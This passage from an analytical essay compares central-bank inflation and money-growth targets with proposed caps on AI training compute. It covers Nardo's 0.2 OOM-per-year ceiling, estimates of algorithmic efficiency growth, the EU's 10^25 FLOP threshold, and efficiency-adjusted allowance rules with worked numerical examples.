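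New Zealand's government and its central bank governor agreed in March 1990 that inflation of 0–2% would count as price stability. In February 1991, with inflation above 6%, Canada announced targets for reducing it to 2% by the end of 1995, with a band of one percentage point on either side. Britain announced a target range of 1–4% in October 1992, three weeks after speculators forced it to stop fixing the pound against other European currencies.

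Friedman had objected that a central bank that responded to current prices would respond too late. These central banks met his objection by forecasting inflation 18 months to two years ahead and raising interest rates if the forecast was above target. In effect, the forecast replaced money as the intermediate target, but the bank could use any information to make the forecast and could change the weight it gave each indicator. If people began to hold more money for reasons unrelated to spending, the forecasters could give money growth less weight without changing the target.

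Central banks with inflation targets did not try to hit them every month. A jump in oil prices raises inflation at once, and a bank would have to cause a recession to cancel the rise immediately. Under the approach King calls "constrained discretion", officials chose how fast to bring inflation back to target and had to defend the choice in published reports and before parliaments. The public could later judge them by average inflation over their period in office. King says target ranges caused trouble early on because nobody could explain the real difference between inflation of 2.9% and 3.1%. Most countries settled on a single figure of 2%.

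This repair moves the problem of a shifting link into the forecast. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at about 5% the following spring, but it peaked at more than twice that. Energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, which no one could have predicted with confidence. But King also blames models that left out money and banks and assumed people would expect inflation to return to 2%. Bank staff concluded in 2026 that their usual framework may have suggested they had more time to react than they did.

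Friedman and Kuttner had raised a more general objection in 1996, when the US Senate was considering a formal target of price stability. They argued that people who write policy rules tend to prepare for the disturbances they have just lived through. The 1975 requirement for money targets, for example, stayed in force long after such targets had become harmful. An inflation target avoids that danger because its link to the goal can't drift, but it can still give bad guidance if rising prices stop being the main problem.

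An inflation target works only if people can measure inflation often and trust the result. In most countries, a statistical office collects many thousands of prices and publishes a monthly consumer price index within a few weeks. Officials therefore learn each month whether inflation is drifting from the target, and outsiders can check them. The central bank also needs an instrument that reliably moves inflation in the right direction, and enough time to correct its errors. Two years of 5% inflation does real harm, but the bank can still bring inflation down afterwards.

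Argentina had to repair its price index before it could target inflation. From 2007 its government interfered with the national statistics institute, which reported inflation of about 10% while private economists estimated more than 20%. A new government rebuilt the index in 2016 and then introduced inflation targets. Inflation stayed far above the targets, and in 2018, during a currency crisis, the central bank replaced them with a promise of zero growth in the monetary base.

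## A fixed yearly cap on training compute

The closest counterpart in AI to Friedman's rule comes from Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post of 30 March on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI. Nardo proposed that all nations, organisations and individuals hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 until 2050. For any single run, the ceiling in a given year is

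log₁₀(FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and rises by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, had suggested the rate. Training compute grew at about that pace before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and developers began to spend much more on compute. Using Epoch's data, Nardo put the growth rate in 2023 at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold.

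Nardo modeled the target on the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* gives no policies for reaching it and no official justification, so that people with different reasons could support the same number. One reader pointed out in a reply that climate targets do not permit a fixed rise in temperature every decade, and preferred a halt until people understood AI systems better.

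A money-growth rule limits a total, whereas Nardo's ceiling limits the largest single run. A small developer may expand as fast as it likes until it reaches the ceiling, and a large one may train any number of models below it. The ceiling's path starts on a fixed date, 1 January 2022. Nardo reasoned that if it started on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks. The fixed path also prevents base drift, because an oversized run in one year does not raise the ceiling for the next.

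The early starting date made the target harder to accept. Nardo estimated that OpenAI had used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released two weeks before the post. The ceiling would not have allowed a run of that size until March 2029. Another reader objected that every other developer would have to accept second place for six years.

### What the target counts

Nardo suggested measuring a model's "effective training footprint", the total FLOP that developers have used to train it since its parameters were random numbers. Further training of any kind counts, so a developer who starts from an existing model has to add that model's footprint to its own. The footprint of a system built from several models is the sum of their footprints.

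The footprint also corrects for algorithmic efficiency. If a major innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a particular test score by a factor of r, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by r. A ceiling on this footprint would therefore limit something close to effective compute.

The correction is incomplete because it applies only to major innovations. Twelve minor innovations that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 would together cut it by a factor of about three without triggering any adjustment. Nardo also left the footprint out of the target, whose wording is "intentionally ambiguous" about measurement. The yearly ceilings start from a chart of uncorrected compute, and the 2029 date for GPT-4 is based on its uncorrected FLOP. With those numbers, the target is a k-percent rule for raw compute, where k is 58.

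### Actual training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year (0.7 OOM) since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nardo's ceiling for 2025 was 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Grok 4 exceeded it by a factor of about 125. The ceiling would not reach Grok 4's level until the middle of 2035.

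A ceiling so far below current practice would be hard to police. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, including hardware and power. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the 2025 ceiling would have cost about $4 million. Many companies could afford to break such a limit, so a regulator would have to watch more than the handful of developers who can afford a run like Grok 4's.

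Readers of the post also worried about a compute overhang, meaning enough hardware to train much larger models than the rules allow, which anyone who broke the rules could use to jump far ahead. One reader wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, and Nardo's ceiling does. But an agreement made in mid-2025 would have started with a hundredfold overhang, because the ceiling runs from 2022.

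### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The effect of a cap on raw compute depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with the same amount. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that people cite most often, about threefold a year. They gathered over 400 language models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, and used the 231 for which they had the necessary data. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

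error = a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens of training text. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year, at a steady rate, and found the rates that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

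Their median estimate was 8.4 months, or growth of 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, or growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. They compared around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fitting. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly untrue. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors accepts that this assumption could have biased the result in either direction and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

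Prediction error on old text collections is also a long way from the abilities that regulators care about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used test scores. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

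capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

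The result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, with a full range of 1 to 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

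The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. For each score level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI's analyst listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. The analyst then fitted a line to those records to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using the analyst's own weights was nearly 60-fold.

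These lines rest on very few models. The fitted rate was about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45 and twofold at 50. A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 were driving the result, since both had used unusually large amounts of compute for their performance. When the analyst removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. Stronger objections are that newer models may score well because their developers trained them with those benchmarks in mind, or because the questions had leaked into the training data. MIRI forecast a 20-fold rate for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

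The larger figures also measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best available performance. Catching up is easier because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. The frontier rate matters more for a cap on the most advanced systems, while catch-up rates indicate how soon many other developers could match an existing model.

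Epoch AI's best guess for the gain across all training, including the stages after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It suspects that much of this gain comes from better training data, on which the largest developers spend billions of dollars. A cap on compute would not limit that spending and might encourage it.

### The arithmetic of the cap

The table combines the 0.2 OOM cap with different rates of improvement in algorithmic efficiency and compares the results with uncapped compute growth of fivefold a year. The last two columns show how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold.

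| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute, no cap | Yearly growth of effective compute, with cap | Years to 1,000×, no cap | Years to 1,000×, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 1.6× | 4.3 | 15 |
| 3× | 15× | 4.8× | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 6× | 30× | 9.5× | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 50× | 16× | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Without gains in algorithmic efficiency, the cap would delay a thousandfold rise in effective compute by more than ten years. If efficiency triples every year, the delay is less than two years. Most of the growth under the cap then comes from efficiency, which the cap doesn't limit: efficiency adds 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, while permitted compute adds 0.2. A central bank would be in a similar position if it held money growth to 5% a year while velocity rose by 12%.

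Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves is as much of a problem as the speed itself. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, effective compute could grow anywhere from about fivefold to sixteenfold a year, depending on which of these estimates is right. By comparison, the American velocity trend that misled Friedman in 1983 was off by only a few percentage points a year.

The same arithmetic shows how long the ceiling would hold back a model as good as Grok 4. In mid-2025 the ceiling was 2 OOM below Grok 4's compute. The ceiling rises by 0.2 OOM a year while the compute required falls, so the gap closes in

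2 ÷ (0.2 + yearly efficiency gain in OOM) years

Without efficiency gains, this takes ten years. With a threefold yearly gain it takes three years, until mid-2028, and with a sixfold gain about two. At MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16-fold, a run within the ceiling would match Grok 4 by the end of 2026. That rate is probably too high for a cap in force from the start, because some of the catching up depends on somebody having trained the larger model.

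The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier while staying just under the 2025 ceiling. It trained DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to figures in the discussion of MIRI's post. The model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, in the highest band that MIRI examined. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 50 with about nine times the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Both compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and DeepSeek could learn from larger models that the cap would have forbidden. Still, the case suggests that a cap on raw compute would have done little to hold down benchmark scores in 2025.

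### Compute that the cap does not count

Under the corset, British banks switched from deposits that the Bank of England counted to bills that it didn't. AI developers have several comparable options, and they were already using all of them before anyone imposed a limit.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the most important of them. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A cap that counted only pretraining would give developers a reason to move compute into this stage. Nardo's footprint includes reinforcement learning, but counting every FLOP of training would still not have been enough in the case of GPT-5.

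OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute in total, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so OpenAI made roughly a year's progress in six months with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that GPT-5 performed better, including on a test of PhD-level science questions.

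Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 on that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5, despite its size, was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

If a regulator had frozen training compute at GPT-4.5's level in February 2025, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5, which is estimated to have used less. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. No such cap existed, and OpenAI changed its methods because the new ones worked better, so this was a structural change of the kind that undermined M1. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more compute again for GPT-6.

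Developers can also use more compute when people run the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and this extra computation does not count as training compute. A reader of MIRI's post pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it answers directly and 50 when it reasons first. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their data suggest that the frontier began to rise almost twice as fast from about April 2024, although their method for detecting such changes often gives false alarms. The extra computation costs money at every use, so it is a poor substitute for training when millions of people want cheap answers. It is a better substitute for a few difficult tasks, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, where one success may be very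 valuable.

Experiments take up another large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to training released models and serving users. Each experiment is a separate run, usually a small one, so a limit on the largest run barely affects them. Developers also use experiments to find the methods that raise algorithmic efficiency. Peter Barnett studied 36 such innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), and doubts that compute caps alone would slow them dramatically.

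A ceiling on the size of a run also doesn't limit how many runs a developer makes. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. GPT-4 used several times the compute that Nardo's ceiling allowed in 2025, so the data centre could have completed more than a hundred permitted runs a month. A developer could use them to search for better methods or to train separate specialist models. Nardo's footprint would count the specialists together if the developer combined them into one system, but the regulator would have to detect that.

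In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the student's compute. Nardo's footprint can also leave out the teacher's compute. It adds the compute of a model from which training starts, but a student can start from random numbers and learn only from the teacher's answers.

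If every teacher model were also trained under the cap, distillation would mainly help smaller developers catch up. But developers have already trained models far above Nardo's cap, and they could keep distilling from those models after a cap took effect. Developers could also run a permitted model for months to write and check training examples for its successor. This would be inference, so it would not count towards either model's cap.

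The regulator could respond by also counting the teacher's compute, the generation of training data and the experiments, and eventually cap a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, which shows that outsiders can at least attempt such totals. A cap on the total would close most of these routes. However, it would also limit how many people could use existing models, a much larger burden than a cap on training imposes, and it would still not limit gains in algorithmic efficiency.

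### The European threshold

The European Union already has a rule based on training compute, but its threshold is fixed, with no schedule for raising it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer may still train and release the model, but has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

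The Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, and it names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance after about two years, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 10^24 FLOP to keep covering models of a given ability. To cover only the few most advanced developers, it would have to raise the threshold. Epoch AI found that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and a projection of current trends gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

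Falling costs add to the difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study, combines the threefold efficiency gain with a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar, which together cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of almost four each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $7 million in two years. Inspectors who want to detect training at that level of ability must therefore monitor more and more hardware, or a great deal from the start.

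A regulator can measure training compute more easily than outsiders can, because it can demand records. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on a remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The plausible range runs from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold, to 10^26. Under a ceiling that rose by 58% a year, the gap between the two ends of that range would equal almost five years of permitted growth.

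### Newer plans

More recent proposals go beyond limiting the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. According to Semafor, the plan proposes that the United States and China pause frontier AI research together for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating, to give the industry time to build safeguards. It still predicts rapid economic growth from AI.

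A pause in research can slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, but a cap on the size of training runs does not. If governments stopped only the large runs and researchers kept improving algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, developers could resume after two years with nine times the effective compute on the same chips. If data centres had also tripled in size by then to serve more users of existing models, the increase would be 27-fold. Semafor's writer doubts the politics more than the economics, and compares the plan's picture of world leadership to a fairy tale.

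ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined in 2026 what would happen to Chinese developers if the United States acted alone. One of its scenarios limits inputs, either the compute that companies use or their use of AI to automate AI research. The newsletter cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

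Its reasoning also provides a rough check on how much a compute cap can slow AI development. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months, each doubling corresponds to a little over three. An American company that gave up half its compute would fall back by about that much. Cutting yearly growth from fivefold to 1.6-fold removes about 1.7 doublings a year, which causes a delay of five to six months for every year the cap lasts. The table's calculation for a threefold efficiency gain gives about five months, although the two methods use different evidence. Because large cuts in compute cause fairly short delays, a country could impose a cap without falling far behind, but the cap would also do little to slow AI development.

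ChinaTalk's other input limit, on the use of AI to automate AI research, would act on efficiency, which could matter much more than compute if automation speeds up the discovery of better methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about 6 OOM, a factor of a million, in the first year after AI systems fully automated the research at a company trying to go as fast as possible. Nobody has observed such a situation, and Epoch's author thinks shortages of compute would probably slow the process. But even if effective compute grew by only 3 OOM, cutting compute growth from 0.7 to 0.2 OOM would make little difference that year. A limit on automated research would target the larger source of growth, but inspectors would have to establish how much of a laboratory's work its AI systems had done, and there is no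 unit for that as simple as FLOP.

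## A cap on effective compute, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency

Since better methods can offset a cap on raw compute, a regulator could cap effective compute instead. It would then set a yearly allowance for compute:

compute allowance = target growth of effective compute − growth of algorithmic efficiency

The Bundesbank calculated its money targets this way and updated the velocity figure each year. The velocity correction was about one percentage point in either direction. For AI, the correction for algorithmic efficiency may be larger than the target, in which case the formula would require compute to shrink.

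### Allowances below zero

For example, a target of 0.6 OOM a year would let effective compute grow fourfold. This is about half the annual growth, in OOM, produced by fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. The table shows what the target allows at different rates of efficiency growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | In OOM | Compute allowance (OOM) | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
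| 2× | 0.30 | +0.30 | Doubles |
| 3× | 0.48 | +0.12 | Grows by a third |
| 4× | 0.60 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 10× | 1.00 | −0.40 | Falls by 60% |
| 50× | 1.70 | −1.10 | Falls by 92% |

The tenfold figure is the personal best guess of Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, for all stages of training. The top and bottom rows use the ends of his 80% interval. Depending on where in that interval the true value falls, the same target could let developers double their compute every year or make them cut it by more than 90%.

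If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after three years of cuts a developer could train with only about 6% of the compute it started with. Its models would still improve, because effective compute would grow fourfold a year. But the chips it could no longer use for training would be a compute overhang. Companies are also planning to increase their compute, not cut it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

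A regulator might refuse to set a negative growth rate for physical compute, because a freeze is easier to defend than a cut. If physical compute were frozen and efficiency grew tenfold a year, effective compute would also grow tenfold a year, and the fourfold target would have no effect.

### The score decides the rate

A regulator could measure efficiency as MIRI did, by the fall in the compute needed to reach a chosen score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold, or 0.41 OOM, a year. At that rate, a 0.6 OOM target would let compute grow by 55% a year.

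The allowance depends on the score at which efficiency gains are measured. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the fitted gain was about 17-fold a year at a score of 30 on the Artificial Analysis index and 26-fold at a score of 35. Meeting the same target would require compute to fall by 76% and 85% a year, respectively.

The difference arises partly because some new methods help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For the same prediction error, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued, the factor would pass 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. Ho cautions in Epoch AI's newsletter that the experiments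 stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

The often-cited estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year comes from research that found a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain at 10^16 FLOP over the same period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. These gains average 0.43 and 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A regulator with a target of 0.6 OOM a year for effective compute would let physical compute grow by about 50% a year on the first estimate and almost threefold on the second.

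A regulator concerned with the most advanced models should use the rate at their scale. That rate is the hardest to measure, because nobody had reached the newest scores a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out in a note on measurement that the cost of a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Newer models often reach scores that earlier ones could not have reached at almost any cost. The regulator would therefore have to measure the rate at scores developers reached some time ago and assume it also holds at the frontier.

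Spending could also be used to measure algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model to a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. Comparing only open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and correcting for cheaper hardware left a fall of about threefold a year from better algorithms. The hardware correction matters because a limit in FLOP should not tighten when chips become cheaper. But the study measures the cost of running models, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

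*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares that result with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for pretraining and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply a halving time of six to eight months, but they are not directly comparable, because the price study covers the cost of running models, not training them. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when he held the data and model size fixed. A regulator would also want to count gains from better data, which also make models more capable.

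### A basket of benchmarks

The prices of bread and rent rise at different rates, so price statisticians average over a basket of goods. Readers replying to Nardo's proposal for a 0.2 OOM cap suggested doing the same for AI. One wanted to limit the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks, which would cover gains from better methods as well as from extra compute. Another preferred to limit training compute, use the basket to adjust the limit, and revise the basket over time to reflect what people used the best systems for.

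A limit on the average score works poorly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can't improve by a quarter in a year, as one that scores 40% can. The adjusted compute limit avoids this problem because it is based on the compute needed to reach a given score, but the regulator still has to choose how to weight the benchmarks. If efficiency grew by 1.0 OOM on coding tests, 0.6 on science questions and 0.2 on reading tests, the average with equal weights would be 0.6, and a target of 0.6 would hold compute constant. If coding counted for half and the others for a quarter each, the average would be 0.7 and compute would have to fall by about 20%.

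Old tests in the basket also have to be replaced, because models often master them within months or a few years. Statisticians link an old basket of goods to a new one by pricing both in the same period. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks through the models tested on several of them, and leave out any model with three or fewer results. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The scale is least certain for the newest and hardest tests, where few models do well. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these tests, which a regulator would need to judge the most advanced models.

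A single scale also hides differences between developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a set of programming tasks than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that used images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Under a direct limit on the average score, the weight given to each test would affect which company reached the limit first.

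One reader pointed out that a basket also rewards developers for moving into subjects it does not cover. He proposed testing existing large models on each new subject and allowing scores there to grow from that starting point at the same rate as in other subjects. That would help with rival kinds of model, but the regulator would still have to notice the new subject in time.

The reader who proposed the basket thought researchers would report scores accurately because they already compete on them. That incentive would change under an efficiency-adjusted limit, because every measured gain in efficiency would cut the next allowance. A developer would benefit from looking inefficient and could keep its best methods out of the models it submitted for testing. Today developers have the opposite incentive, to train models specifically for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.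 The regulator would run into Goodhart's law in its narrow sense, because it would have estimated past efficiency growth from scores that were probably too high and would then have to set limits using scores that might be too low.

Averages also work better for prices than for dangerous capabilities. A family that pays more for bread may save on clothes, but slow progress in translation does not offset a sudden improvement in finding software flaws. A regulator would need to track the fastest-improving dangerous capabilities separately, regardless of the average.

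### A worked example

Even accurate measurements arrive late, because testers can score this year's models only after developers have trained them. The regulator therefore has to base each allowance on last year's efficiency growth. Suppose efficiency grows by 0.5 OOM in each of years 1 and 2, 0.8 in year 3 and 1.2 in year 4, then stays at 1.2 in year 5. The target is still 0.6, and effective compute is on its target path at the end of year 1.

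| Year | Efficiency growth | Compute allowance | Growth of effective compute | Distance above target path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The regulator follows its rule exactly every year. It cuts compute by 37% in year 4, yet effective compute grows tenfold, faster than in any earlier year. Each year, growth in effective compute misses its target by the change in efficiency growth since the year before, which is zero in year 2, 0.3 OOM in year 3 and 0.4 OOM in year 4. After four years, effective compute is five times as high as intended.

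If efficiency growth then settles at 1.2 OOM, the rule hits its target from year 5 onward, but effective compute remains five times too high, which is base drift again. If efficiency growth keeps rising, the rule misses its target every year.

McCallum's rule dealt with past misses by keeping the target path fixed and correcting part of the gap each period. The equivalent here is

allowance = target − last year's efficiency growth − λ × distance above the target path

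with λ as the share of the gap that the regulator tries to close in a year. The next table uses λ = 0.5.

| Year | Compute allowance | Change in compute | Growth of effective compute | Distance above target path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.1 | +26% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −55% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −0.875 | −87% | 0.325 | 0.275 |

The correction brings effective compute back towards its path, to about twice the intended level after year 5, but compute has to fall by 94% over two years. With λ = 1, the regulator would close the gap by the end of year 5, but would have to cut compute by 90% in that year alone. A regulator whose only instrument is compute has to make the whole correction by cutting it, whereas a central bank that overshoots can wait for interest rates to slow spending.

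The correction also depends on an accurate measure of E. If McCallum's estimate of velocity was wrong, nominal GDP would leave its path and the rule would respond. The regulator has no such independent figure, because it calculates effective compute from its own estimate of efficiency. Suppose the target for effective compute is growth of 0.6 OOM a year, and efficiency grows by 0.8 but the index shows 0.5. The regulator allows compute to grow by 0.1, records growth of 0.6 in effective compute and finds no gap to correct. Effective compute is actually growing by 0.9 OOM a year, and after five years it is about thirty times as high as intended.

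A separate measure of capability could expose such an error. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that each additional OOM of effective compute raises the ECI by about 15 points, so a target of 0.6 OOM a year should raise it by about 9 points a year. If the index rose by 14 instead, the regulator would know that something was wrong, but not whether the efficiency estimate had failed or the link between effective compute and capability had changed.

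### If efficiency depends on compute

A cap might change the rate of efficiency growth, which the allowance formula takes as given and subtracts. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and a limit on all compute would cover those experiments too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and that ideas get harder to find. Once growth is steady, their model implies

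growth of efficiency = m × growth of experimental compute

The factor m is larger if extra experiments yield more ideas, and smaller if ideas quickly become scarce. One estimate from OpenAI's history implies that m is about 0.95. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows at 1 + m times that rate, which is nearly double if m is 0.95. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of effective compute, because algorithmic efficiency also improves more slowly.

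Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. The researchers also compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope between compute and time horizon explained about 90% of the remaining variation.

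They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and models that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years late. They call their evidence limited. Compute and time horizons both grew smoothly over the same years, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, since OpenAI's staff also grew. When they add the number of researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

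If the model is right, a cap on all compute works better than the earlier arithmetic suggests, but a rule that reacts to last year's efficiency growth makes effective compute growth swing from year to year. Suppose the target is 0.6 OOM a year and efficiency grew by 0.5 in the year before the cap, so the regulator allows compute to grow by 0.1. With m at 0.95, efficiency then grows by only about 0.1 and effective compute by 0.2, a third of the target. The regulator responds by allowing 0.5 the next year. Efficiency growth recovers to almost 0.5, and effective compute grows by about 1.0. The allowance then drops back to about 0.1. The swings shrink by only 5% a year.

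A regulator who knew m could avoid this by letting compute grow by 0.6 ÷ 1.95, or 0.31 OOM a year, roughly doubling it annually. The swings would also fade quickly if researchers matter as much as Whitfill and colleagues' second version assumes. In either case, a multi-year average of efficiency growth, like McCallum's average of velocity, would reduce the swings, but the regulator would be slower to notice a lasting change.

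All this requires the cap to cover experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

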